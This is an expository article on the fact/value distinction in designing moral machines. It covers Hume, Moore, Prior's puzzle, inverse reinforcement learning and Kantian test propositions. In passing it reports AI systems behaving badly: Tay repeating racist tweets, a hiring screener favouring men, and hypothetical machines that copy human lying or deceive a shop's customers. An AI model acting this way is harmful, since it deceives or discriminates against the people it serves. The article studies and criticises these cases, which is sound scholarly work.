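# The fact/value distinction in the design of moral machines

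## What the fact/value distinction is and how it entered machine ethics

The fact/value distinction separates statements about how things are from statements about how they ought to be, or about whether they are good or bad. Philosophers have argued over it since the eighteenth century, mostly with human reasoning in mind. It became a question for engineers when researchers began to design machines that make moral decisions, because a designer has to choose a source for the machine's values. Some designs take facts from a system that learns from data and values from principles that people have justified on other grounds. Critics doubt that facts and values can be separated cleanly enough for such a design to work.

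A descriptive statement is about how things are, such as "The grass is green". Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out in *Taking Principles Seriously* that "Many people find deception to be unethical" is also descriptive. Despite the word "unethical", a pollster could check the sentence by asking enough people, and it would stay true even if there were nothing wrong with deception. A normative statement is about what someone ought to do or has reason to do, such as "You ought not to murder." An evaluative statement is about whether something is good or bad, in general or in some respect, such as "This is a bad watch." Kim and colleagues class "good" and "bad" as normative too, and for many purposes the difference between normative and evaluative statements is small. It becomes clear when somebody criticises a thing without telling anyone to do anything about it.

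Kim and colleagues emphasize that the word "values" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean what people happen to prefer, or it can mean ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend. A machine that has learnt what the people of a town prefer has learnt facts about them, but it may not have learnt how to treat them well.

### Hume and Moore

David Hume raised the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that every system of morality he had read began with claims about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then moved without notice to claims joined by "ought" and "ought not". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wanted writers to explain how it could follow from others "entirely different from it". Later philosophers turned this request into the thesis, now called Hume's law or the is–ought gap, that no normative conclusion follows validly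 from purely descriptive premises. Scholars still disagree about whether Hume himself held it.

The thesis needs careful wording because a valid argument can have a descriptive premise and a conclusion that contains a moral word. For example, "The Sun is yellow" entails "Either the Sun is yellow or murder is wrong", but nobody could learn from this whether murder is wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore borrow a formulation from the philosopher Daniel Singer: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." The word "relevantly" excludes conclusions like the one about the Sun.

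Other counterexamples are harder to dismiss. John Searle argued that "Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars" entails that Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars, because anyone who promises thereby takes on an obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the general form of the standard reply from defenders of the gap, which is that if such an inference is valid, its premises must already have evaluative content, perhaps covertly. This reply preserves the thesis, but it concedes that "promised" is partly normative, so a seemingly plain report of what Jones did was never purely descriptive.

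G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), was concerned with definition rather than inference. He argued that if "good" meant "pleasant", the question "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as idle as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" Yet a person who knows what both words mean can still wonder about the answer. Moore thought the question would remain open if any other natural property replaced pleasantness. He concluded that goodness is simple and indefinable, much as yellow is, and called the attempt to define it in natural terms the "naturalistic fallacy". William Frankena replied in 1939 that an open question proves less than Moore supposed, because people can sensibly ask whether two things are identical even when they are. For example, people could sensibly wonder whether water is H2O.

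Hume's point is about which conclusions follow from which premises, and Moore's is about what goodness is, so one could be wrong even if the other is right. Suppose goodness turned out to be pleasantness, as water turned out to be H2O. Moore would be wrong, but an argument from "This is pleasant" to "This is good" would still need the evaluative premise that whatever is pleasant is good, so the is–ought gap would remain.

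Writers on AI tend to use Moore's term "naturalistic fallacy" for Hume's is-ought problem. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) brought the term into the discussion of value alignment, the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or sound ethical principles. In their 2021 paper, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker explain the fallacy as the attempt to derive "ought" from "is". Bernard Williams thought the term a "spectacular misnomer" even as Moore used it. The choice of term matters little as long as nobody reads Moore's doctrine about goodness into an argument that relies only on Hume's point.

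### Four claims under one name

People who defend or attack "the fact/value distinction" often have different claims in mind. This section separates four of them to help the reader, but the division is not a doctrine from the literature.

1. The logical claim: no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a normative conclusion.
2. The conceptual claim: every concept is either descriptive or normative, and none is both.
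3. The epistemic claim: a person or a machine can find out the relevant facts without any skill in evaluating.
4. The architectural claim: a machine can have one module for facts and another for values.

Only the logical claim is the is–ought gap, and the other claims do not follow from it. One example, which relies on the difference between thin and thick concepts, is enough to show this. A thin concept, such as *good* or *wrong*, is evaluative or normative and has little descriptive content. A thick concept, such as *cruel* or *courageous*, is both evaluative and substantially descriptive.

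In a hypothetical case, a nurse gets a weeping patient out of bed and makes him walk the length of a corridor. A machine monitoring the ward infers that the nurse acted wrongly from two premises: cruelty is wrong, and what the nurse did was cruel. The argument is valid, and it is consistent with Hume's claim that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" alone, because "cruelty is wrong" is a normative premise.

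The other premise, "What the nurse did was cruel", would have to come from the fact module in a split design. Calling the act cruel condemns it as well as describing it, so if *cruel* is a thick concept, the conceptual claim is false. A recording of the tears, the walking and the patient's pulse would not be enough for the machine to tell whether the nurse was cruel, since the same recording fits good physiotherapy after a hip operation. To tell the two apart, an observer may need some sense of what the pain is for and how much of it a decent person would impose. If so, the epistemic claim is false as well. The engineers could still build two modules and label one of them "facts", but that module's outputs would include moral judgements, and the architectural claim would hold in name only. Someone can accept all of this and still believe that no "ought" follows from an "is".

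The "ifs" in that example matter, because all cruel acts might share some descriptive pattern that no other acts have. A machine could then use the pattern to identify cruelty without any feeling for what is bad about it, even though the concept is thick. Philosophers disagree about whether such patterns exist, and the feasibility of a split design depends largely on the answer.

The example also explains how McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, can reject the design of Kim and colleagues without disputing Hume's logical claim. He doubts whether anyone can separate the normative from the descriptive "so cleanly" in the ideas of a person, humanity, and treating somebody as a mere means.

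The fact/value distinction is also ambiguous about what a value judgement is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a strong distinction between description and evaluation from a weak one. The strong distinction comes from traditional non-cognitivism, the view that moral statements do not express beliefs. On this view, words such as "good" and "right" do not express beliefs or pick out properties in the world, as descriptive words can. Speakers use them to express attitudes, to commend or to condemn, so evaluations cannot be factual. Philosophers often mean this strong distinction when they write of "the fact/value distinction". The weak distinction counts every predicate that is not evaluative as descriptive, and leaves open whether evaluations can also state facts. Moore could accept the weak distinction but not the strong one, because he believed that there are truths about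 goodness even though he denied that anyone could define it in natural terms.

The two versions have different consequences for a designer. If the strong distinction is right, there is no fact of cruelty for a neural network to detect, only facts about how people behave and what attitudes they have. If only the weak distinction holds, there may be such a fact, and the remaining question is the more practical one of whether a given system can detect it. The split design does not require the strong version. Singer's formulation of the gap is only about valid argument, so a person can accept it on either view.

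### Where a moral machine gets its values

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) describe machine ethics as an emerging field that seeks to implement moral decision-making in computers and robots. It concerns what the machines themselves do, whereas computer ethics had dealt mainly with what people do with computers. They open with the case of a driverless train, which several cities and airports already had. The train is out of control, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and they ask whether we want the system to take that into account, and how. They put off the question of whether a machine could be a genuine moral agent, and saw the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents.

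A year earlier, in *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach had discussed top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies for the task. Wallach and Allen kept these categories in their 2008 book, *Moral Machines*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they aim only at "functional morality", meaning that the machine should monitor and regulate its behaviour in light of the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect. A machine would not have to be conscious to meet that standard, but it would need some way of telling what counts as a harm or a duty.

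In a top-down approach, the designer encodes an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, and the machine uses it to rank its options. Anyone can inspect the source of the values. But Allen and colleagues complained that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that some look impossible to compute because an action's consequences have no end. Wong and Simon (2020), in *Thinking about ‘ethics’ in the ethics of AI*, add that the designer first has to find and defend an uncontroversial theory among conflicting traditions.

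In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns what is right from its environment or from examples. Wallach (2007) traced the inspiration to the theory of evolution, developmental psychology, theories of learning, and engineers' practice of tuning a system until it reaches some goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is similar. Human evaluators choose between alternative answers from a language model, and their choices serve as rewards in its training. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik note that modern language models depend heavily on this method. They also raise the usual worry that designers have no control over what a machine learns from the bottom up.

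Wong and Simon raise a different worry, which would remain even if designers had perfect control. They argue that bottom-up systems infer what is ethical from what is popular or commonly held to be ethical, and that neither is a justification. This applies the is–ought gap to an engineering method. Allen and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2006, writing that some philosophers would think that bringing psychology into machine ethics confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. They replied that insisting on keeping human psychology out takes a premature stand on open questions, such as how far the right emotional reactions are part of normal moral development. The distinction therefore entered the field as an objection that some of its founders thought premature. In 2018, Kim and colleagues treated avoiding the fallacy as a requirement for any account of value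 alignment.

A hybrid approach, which combines explicit principles with learning, seems a sensible compromise. People seem to work that way. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Colin Allen said that moral agency "involves a hybrid of bottom up and top down processes", often on different time scales. We ask some questions before we act and return to others afterwards, hoping to do better next time. He said that duties, consequences and dispositions all count, and none is paramount. He thought that builders were a long way from making machines that sophisticated.

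But "hybrid" only means that a machine has both parts, and doesn't specify which one supplies the values. A delivery robot in a hospital might learn, by watching the staff, that nobody wakes patients before six. It could store this as a fact about what staff do and patients like, and consider that fact when applying a principle about respecting patients. Or it could store it as a rule to follow. The robot's behaviour would usually look the same either way. But if the staff also habitually ignored calls from patients who did not speak their language, a robot that turns habits into rules would adopt that rule too, and nothing in its design would mark one rule as worse than the other.

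Kim and colleagues apply this point to a hybrid that Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed in 2017, in which explicit ethical rules constrain what a machine learns through inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Kim and colleagues largely agree with the proposal, but they ask what the machine is learning where the rules leave it free. If it is learning ethical norms, the is–ought gap reappears there, and if it is learning facts, those facts cannot become "oughts" by themselves. They answer that learning should do "none of the normative work". The principles yield statements that must be true for an action to be ethical, and the learned system only checks whether they are true. It may report what people value, but that is just another fact to which the principles are applied.

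A designer does not have to accept that answer. In Allen's account, experience helps to correct moral responses as well as inform them, so learning would contribute some of the values. But the designer does have to settle the question. Otherwise, when the machine does wrong, nobody can tell whether the mistake was in its facts or its principles, or who should have caught it.

Kim and colleagues hold that independently justified principles should supply all of a machine's values and that learning should supply only the facts. McDonald replies that some of the notions a Kantian machine most needs cannot be divided in that way, and he thinks people should hesitate to deploy autonomous machines until someone can build one that recognises the value of persons. Kim and colleagues could answer him by drawing on philosophers who believe that a thick concept splits into a description and an evaluation,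 but other philosophers deny this, which strengthens McDonald's case. A rival approach abandons the division and has machines learn moral judgement as a whole from people's verdicts on cases, at the risk that they will also learn people's mistakes.

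## The case for keeping facts and principles apart

A machine that learns from people's conduct will learn their lies and prejudices along with their kindness. With this danger in mind, Kim and colleagues distinguished mimetic from anchored value alignment in 2018. Mimetic alignment imitates human activity that bears on values, such as people's choices, survey answers, or talk about right and wrong. Anchored alignment ties a machine's behaviour to intrinsic values, whose worth does not derive from anything deeper. They count health and fairness as intrinsic values, while money and guns matter only for what people can get with them. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored machine would always be honest, with the usual exceptions for cases like a gunman asking where your spouse is.

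The mimetic machine copies people's dishonesty, and it also relies on a bad inference from what people do to what is right. Kim and colleagues consider the argument "Few people tell the truth; therefore, not telling the truth is ethical." The premise is about how common lying is, so it doesn't support any conclusion about whether lying is right. If everyone became honest, the machine would too, but its honesty would be no better justified than its lying had been.

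The best-known example in the case for keeping facts and principles apart is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from users. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic tweets, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Strictly speaking, Tay drew no conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Microsoft wanted it to chat, not to give moral guidance, so the episode illustrates the danger of imitation but doesn't test any method of teaching ethics. Amazon's attempt to automate the screening of job applicants fits the argument better, because the system turned a record of past hiring into advice about whom to hire. Amazon gave up the project after it found that the data came mostly from men and that the system's predictions favoured them.

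Imitation can also produce good behaviour, as when Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learnt to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) remark that the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" in a jostling New York crowd. They describe the wheelchair as a case of bottom-up learning that avoids the naturalistic fallacy, because its designers applied ethical principles when they chose the training set. But they object that it does not show how to combine ethical principles with observation systematically.

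The same thing happens on a larger scale with the Moral Machine, an MIT Media Lab website that asks visitors which people a driverless car should spare. It has collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. If people in some country cared less about the lives of an ethnic minority, cars that followed their preferences would be less likely to spare members of that minority. The website's scenarios never mention ethnicity, but leaving it out is itself an ethical choice. Kim and colleagues call the result "bad anthropology" as well as unsound ethics, since it hides a prejudice that people have and leaves their other preferences unexamined. Counting votes does not settle what is right either. One group of researchers proposed treating the option with the most points as the right one, and Kim and colleagues respond with the example of Pennsylvania, where a convention voted 77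 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote.

### Better teachers and the missing premise

Kim and colleagues think that finding better people for a machine to imitate is harder than it looks, because of what psychologists call bounded ethicality. Influences that people often do not notice lead them to act against their own moral beliefs, and a machine that imitated them faithfully would copy these failings. Implicit associations about race and gender affect whom employers hire and how they rate workers' skills. People favour their own group and themselves, and overlook wrongdoing by themselves and others. They judge an action more harshly when they dislike how it turned out, and they tend to forget about their own cheating.

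In all these cases people fall short of their own standards. A machine might therefore do better to learn from people's careful moral judgements than from their conduct. Anderson and Anderson took this approach with a program that looks for general principles behind the intuitions of professional ethicists. Kim and colleagues object that biases and irrelevant factors sway the moral intuitions of professional ethicists as much as those of lay people, citing five studies published between 2012 and 2020.

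They also have an argument that does not depend on those studies. Even if ethicists are usually right, nobody can check this without an independent way of telling which answers are right, and anyone who had one could build it into the machine and leave the ethicists out. This argument is slightly too strong, because a hospital can test a doctor on cases with known answers and then trust her with cases without them. In the same way, designers might have principles good enough to mark an ethicist's answers about slavery but not to settle every dispute about privacy. Still, those principles have to come from somewhere other than the ethicists' opinions, which is what the argument requires.

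The evidence of bias is also a problem for people who favor principles, because the philosophers who hold and defend principles can be biased too. Kim and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by deriving their principles from the logical structure of action instead of from intuition. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes a broader threat. Someone who discovers that a pill caused her belief that baobab trees are native to Australia should stop relying on that belief, even though it could still be true. If natural selection shaped our values in a similar way, without tracking moral truth, our principles may be no better supported than our preferences. Telling the machine to follow "the true moral theory" would not help, because choosing that criterion is also a value judgement. Some debunking arguments target only particular values, and Greene uses one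 against deontological values, the kind Kim and colleagues rely on. Dale and Saad stress that it is extremely controversial whether such arguments are sound. Still, separating principles from facts does not make the principles true, and at most shows people where to look for a mistake.

A simpler defense of imitation adds the premise that machines ought to have our values. The inference from what people value to what a machine should do then becomes valid. Kim and colleagues grant this but dispute the premise. Most people cheat a little, so a machine with our values would too. People also do not want to have all the values they see in others, so a machine that adopted all of them would go against what people want. In 2021 Kim and colleagues added that the original problem recurs when somebody asks what justifies the premise. If the answer cites only facts about people, the inference is invalid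 for the same reason as before. If it cites a principle, the machine's values depend on a principle after all.

This argument works well against copying people "no matter what", but not against more modest premises. Dale and Saad allow that there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its owner's preferences if the assistant can affect nobody else. That seems right, but it is a principle about when preferences should count, and it doesn't come from the owner's preferences.

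Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining three techniques engineers can use to avoid writing down moral principles. They can have a machine imitate a moral expert, infer values from large sets of data about behaviour, or let simulated agents evolve and keep the most moral. Somebody must still decide, depending on the technique, who the expert is, whether the data should include sociopaths, or what makes one agent more moral than another. Gabriel appeals directly to the distinction between facts and values, arguing that studying what people do or believe cannot settle what ought to be done, because people could be mistaken.

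Because people disagree deeply about morality, he looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than recommending that designers find the correct moral theory and install it. He also doubts that engineers can build a value-free optimiser now and load any principles they like later, because reinforcement learning maximises a total reward over time, which suits utilitarianism better than it suits a theory of rights. Someone can therefore fully accept the is–ought gap and still disagree with Kim and colleagues about where principles come from and how easily engineers can build them into a machine.

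Luca Rivelli argues in "The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle" (proceedings of IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI*, 2025) that even moral philosophy, which is full of "oughts", is only more descriptive data for a language model. On his account, the model learns "lying is wrong" as a fact about which words tend to follow which. Moral philosophy also contains rival theories. Either the engineers choose among them when they select the texts, or nothing in the model's data shows which one is correct.

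Rivelli adds a constraint from mathematics. The no-free-lunch theorems of Wolpert and Macready show that, averaged over all conceivable problems, no learning algorithm does better than any other. Engineers therefore have to build in assumptions to get good results on the problems they care about, and some of these assumptions have moral consequences. For example, a hospital's model might label a patient "high-risk" only if the estimated probability is at least 0.80. This high threshold prevents false alarms and saves money but misses more early cases. Rivelli's last constraint is that applying an abstract norm to a real situation requires the people affected to have a say. He admits that this is the weakest of the three, and that machines that keep learning from the world might partly overcome it.

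These arguments show that people make moral choices at some point in building any such system, including Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements. But that is compatible with almost any design. Rivelli concedes that there are still not many attempts at purely data-driven ethics, so his criticism applies to few systems. His hospital example should also worry people who want a clean split between facts and principles. Whoever chose 0.80 had already weighed money against missed illness, so "high-risk" includes a value judgement even though it looks like a fact that a learned module would output.

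### Prior's puzzle

The case for separation relies on the is–ought gap, and arguments like the one about the yellow Sun make the gap hard to state. A. N. Prior published several in 1960, the most famous of which is about tea:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

"Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot." If that conclusion is normative, a normative conclusion has followed from a descriptive premise. If it is not, we can combine it with another descriptive premise, "Tea-drinking is not common in England," to derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. That is certainly normative, so in both cases an "ought" follows from an "is".

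Whether the "ought" in the tea conclusion is idle depends on the argument in which the sentence occurs, so such sentences can't be identified and excluded by looking at them alone. Prior anticipated the attempt to exclude them. He derived the same sentence from the premises that anyone who does what is not common in England ought to be shot and that all New Zealanders drink tea. In this argument the "ought" has some force, because the conclusion implies that New Zealanders ought to be shot if tea-drinking turns out not to be common in England.

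Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, considers another repair, which applies the gap only to simple conclusions of the form "so-and-so ought to do such-and-such". This excludes some conclusions that the gap should cover. "Either Jane ought to eat tomato soup, or Ange ought to buy garlic bread" is not simple, but it would be astonishing if it followed from plain facts. The restricted version also fails for some simple conclusions. If "to flurg" means to do something one ought not to do in front of children, then "Lauren is in front of children" entails the simple conclusion "Lauren ought not to flurg".

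Singer's solution is to ask what a conclusion tells someone who already accepts the premises. This is the purpose of the word "relevantly" in his version of the gap, which Kim and colleagues adopt. Prior's argument has four possibilities to consider:

| Is tea-drinking common in England? | Ought all New Zealanders to be shot? | The premise | The conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | allows it | allows it |
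| Yes | No | allows it | allows it |
| No | Yes | rules it out | allows it |
| No | No | rules it out | rules it out |

The conclusion rules out only the bottom row, which the premise already rules out. Someone who accepts the premise is left with the top two rows, and the conclusion gives no basis for choosing between them. So the conclusion is not relevantly normative here.

If the premise is instead that tea-drinking is *not* common, only the bottom two rows remain. Adding "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" removes the last row, leaving only the one in which all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The added sentence does make a normative difference in this argument, so it counts as a normative premise, and the "ought" has not come from facts alone. The same test resolves the flurging example. Given that Lauren is in front of children, "Lauren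 ought not to flurg" means only that she ought not to do what she ought not to do.

Another of Prior's examples is closer to the design of moral machines. "Undertakers are church officers" implies that if church officers ought to be reverent, so ought undertakers. The fact extends any such duty to undertakers, but it does not show that anybody ought to be reverent. Kim and colleagues give learned facts the same role: the machine uses them to determine which cases a principle covers.

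In 2018, Kim and colleagues stated the requirement slightly differently. They held that if a conclusion is normative (Nc) and the premises fully ground it (Gc), then at least one premise is normative (Np): (Nc ∧ Gc) → Np. They accepted that arguments like Prior's are valid but called the normative part of the conclusion groundless, since nothing in the premises bears on it. The difference between the two treatments has no practical effect for a designer, because under either one Prior's trick cannot produce an "ought" that a machine could act on.

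### Behaviour and what people want

The argument so far assumes that a machine can learn what people value, and that the difficulty lies in deriving from this what it ought to do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even what people value does not follow from their behaviour. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, which represents a person's preferences as a reward function R, a numerical measure of how much the person wants each action in each situation. People do not always choose what they most want, so the machine also needs a *planner* p, which represents how the person turns wants into choices, including any mistakes. If the machine observes the policy π, the person's choices in every situation, it must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

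Far too many pairs of planner and reward function are compatible with any given policy. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

A small invented example shows how bad this is. A fishmonger returns the money whenever a customer overpays, and lies whenever a customer asks if yesterday's fish is fresh. A machine has watched him for years and can predict him perfectly. Here are four accounts of what he wants:

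| Account | Reward for returning / keeping the money | Reward for telling the truth / lying | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent, with no wants | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | returns money and lies regardless |
| Weak-willed | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | takes the higher reward with money, the lower with fish |

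All four fishmongers return the money and lie about the fish. The anti-rational one wants to keep the money and tell the truth, but he always does the opposite of what he wants. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, just as two minus signs cancel in arithmetic: (−p)(−R) = p(R). Watching the fishmonger for longer would not show which account is right, because they agree about every choice he could make. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that the relative probability of two theories never changes if they make the same predictions. This doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to predict the fishmonger. It matters a great deal if the machine is going to run the shop for him, because it should lie to his customers if the rational account is right, but not if the weak-willed account is.

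When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this approach fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Changing two signs takes very little extra code, so the anti-rational account is about as simple as the rational one. The indifferent account is also close to the shortest possible. A realistic account of a human is probably much longer, because it must specify many odd details. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influence what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

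Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are more complex, but they have not proved it and present it as a conjecture. Critics have objected that, by similar reasoning, physicists could not use simplicity to separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, which they seem to do. Even if the critics are right about simplicity, this does not affect the basic result that behaviour without further assumptions does not determine what someone wants.

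To break the tie, the machine needs an assumption about how people's wants relate to their behaviour. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, so that they choose an action a in a situation s with probability proportional to exp(βR(s, a)), where β is greater than zero. This means that people make mistakes but tend towards what they want. The assumption rules out the anti-rational fishmonger, for whom β would be negative. It rules out the indifferent one because somebody with equal rewards for both options would choose between them at random, and the fishmonger never varies. It also rules out the weak-willed one, so the machine concludes that the fishmonger likes lying. If he goes home ashamed every evening and the designers assume that shame marks a mistake, the machine concludes instead that he is weak-willed. It could observe his shame, but it could not learn from observation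 alone whether to treat shame as a sign of error or as, say, a bad habit. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they encode views about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. The two think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

Later work has measured the problem without removing the need for assumptions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the most common models of behaviour. It also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person may depart from a model before the machine draws the wrong conclusion. Engineers can use these results to judge how serious a bad assumption is, but not to determine which assumption is true of human beings. According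 to the paper, no simple model can fully capture how preferences relate to behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem, with the reward function as the "ought". This conflates two steps. What the fishmonger wants is a fact about him, and whether he ought to have it is a separate question. Their theorem concerns the step from behaviour to wants, while Hume's gap lies between wants and "oughts". A purely imitative machine has to take both steps, which strengthens the case against it. But the result is also a problem for the hybrid design, because its learned part must identify what people prefer, and doing so already depends on somebody's view of rational conduct.

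### How far the gap reaches

Ethical naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, and some think this can close the gap between facts and values. Finlay (2021), in *Oughts and Ends*, starts from the "ought" of prediction, as in "The train ought to be here by now", which is about probability. He argues that "In order that the bread rise, you ought to add yeast" uses the same "ought" relative to an end, and he extends the theory to moral uses. If he is right, a machine that is good at estimating probabilities could discover many "oughts", but somebody would still have to decide which ends it should serve. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues against realists that even if there are facts about what we ought to do and we know many of them, knowing them does not settle what to do. A machine could have a complete and accurate list of such facts and still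 not act on it unless its designers had made it do so.

Naturalists can also accept the logical gap between "is" and "ought". Pigden, in *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989), separates this gap from the claims that moral words differ in meaning from all natural ones and that special non-natural properties exist for moral judgements to be about. He treats the gap as one case of a general rule that valid arguments introduce nothing really new. Except in trivial cases, no conclusion about otters follows from premises that are not about otters, but this does not mean that otters cannot be observed. Similarly, an argument from facts to an "ought" needs a premise linking the two, but the logical gap does not show that people must find that premise by pure reasoning.

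Some philosophers dispute even the logical thesis. Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, challenges Toomas Karmo's claim that no argument from purely non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion could be sound. *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There* treats the matter as practical, since philosophers can write the rules of inference to either forbid or permit the move from "is" to "ought". Neither objection helps a designer much. If the rules let a machine infer "it is right" from "most people do it", people will want to know why anyone adopted those rules.

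A more troublesome reply is that the is–ought gap concerns deductively valid arguments, which machine learning hardly ever uses. Forecasters use records of past weather even though nothing about tomorrow's weather follows validly from them. Magnus compares the gap with the problem of induction for this reason. A designer could treat careful people's moral judgements as fallible evidence of what is right, without claiming that they entail it. This still assumes that careful people tend to get morality right, which is hardly a plain fact, but it is a much more modest assumption than a set of Kantian principles written in logic.

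Kim and colleagues concede that bottom-up learning does not automatically commit the naturalistic fallacy, particularly if ethical principles validate the norms that the machine learns. Designers could respect the gap between facts and values by letting a machine learn moral judgement entirely from examples, then checking its verdicts against principles they were prepared to defend. Kim and colleagues want a stricter method, in which principles yield test propositions and learning is used only to find out whether these are true. They prefer this method for its rigour and transparency, but the gap alone does not require it.

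The case for separation therefore establishes the logical claim. Anyone whose machine gives moral guidance has relied on at least one normative premise and should be ready to defend it. The conceptual claim, that no concept is both descriptive and normative, remains unproved, and Singer seems to reject it. In a footnote he compares "flurg" with the ordinary word "obnoxious", which applies to people who are, for example, loud or unrelenting and ought not to be. A fact module's report that a guest was obnoxious would already be normative, like the report that the nurse was cruel. The epistemic claim, that someone could gather all the relevant facts without any skill in evaluating, is also unproved, since the designers had to decide which of the fishmonger's habits were mistakes in order to find out what he wanted.

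## How the hybrid framework turns principles into factual questions

Kim and colleagues derive their principles from the structure of action. A sneeze has only causes, but a theft also has reasons, the considerations that the thief thinks justify it. These reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain why she did it. If she thinks they justify her own theft, then to be consistent she must accept that they would justify the same theft by anyone else to whom they apply. Kim and colleagues call this the universality of reason, and all their principles rely on it. They try to show only that this Kantian approach combines well with a system that learns from data, not that it is better than other ethical theories.

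### Action plans

An action plan consists of an action and the reasons the agent takes to justify it. Kim and colleagues write it like this:

C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

This reads "Agent a takes the conditions C to justify doing A." C(a) means the conditions hold for agent a, and A(a) means a does the action. The arrow represents agent a's reasoning, not logical entailment. It has a small a attached because somebody else might think the same conditions do not justify any action.

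Programmers can easily turn an action plan into code, because "if these conditions hold, do A" is already a rule that a computer can follow. Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of explicit rules. In a self-driving car, for example, the agent a is the person who designed the software, not the machine. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), an earlier version of the framework, Hooker and Kim consider machines autonomous only in the sense that they run on internal rules without constant human control.

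### The watch and the siren

The *generalization principle* requires an agent to be able to act on her reasons in a world where everyone else acts on them too:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The symbols in this formula and the two later ones have these readings:

| Symbol | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| ◇ₐ | "agent a can rationally believe that" |
| □ₐ | "rationality requires agent a to believe that" |
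| P( ) | "it is physically possible that" |
| ∀x | "for every agent x" |
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | "and", "or", "not" |
| → | "if … then" |

The whole formula therefore means that agent *a* can rationally believe it is physically possible for everyone to have this action plan while the reasons still hold for *a* and *a* does the action.

Suppose somebody sees watches on open display in a shop and steals one. She has two reasons: she would like to have an item on display (C₁), and she can get away with stealing it (C₂). Kim and colleagues write "item" rather than "watch" because she would have taken a bracelet on the same grounds. Putting her reasons and her action (A₁) into the formula gives a *test proposition*, which must be true if her plan is to be ethical:

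◇ₐP(∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a))

If everyone stole whenever they wanted something and could get away with it, shops would install security measures, and the thief could no longer get away with it, so one of her reasons would no longer hold. She can't rationally believe otherwise, so the test proposition is false and the theft is unethical. Kim and colleagues suggest that a machine could get the evidence by collecting shop owners' answers about how they would react to widespread theft. Records of what shops did when thefts rose would also help, and neither kind of evidence requires asking the owners whether stealing is wrong.

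The second case is an ambulance that uses its siren and lights whenever they would shorten a trip, even without an emergency. The test proposition is that the designer of the ambulance's software can rationally believe that sirens would still shorten trips if every ambulance used them on every trip. If a survey or traffic study showed that most drivers would start to ignore sirens, the proposition would be false. A plan to use the siren only in emergencies would pass, since ambulances already do this and drivers still pull over.

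People could cheat on this test by describing their reasons very narrowly. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss and traffic is heavy. Few drivers are ever in that position, so sirens would still work if they all did the same. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that being on time is important. A plan based on that reason fails the test, because the city would soon crack down on so many false emergencies. Hooker and Kim therefore require the reasons in a plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning.

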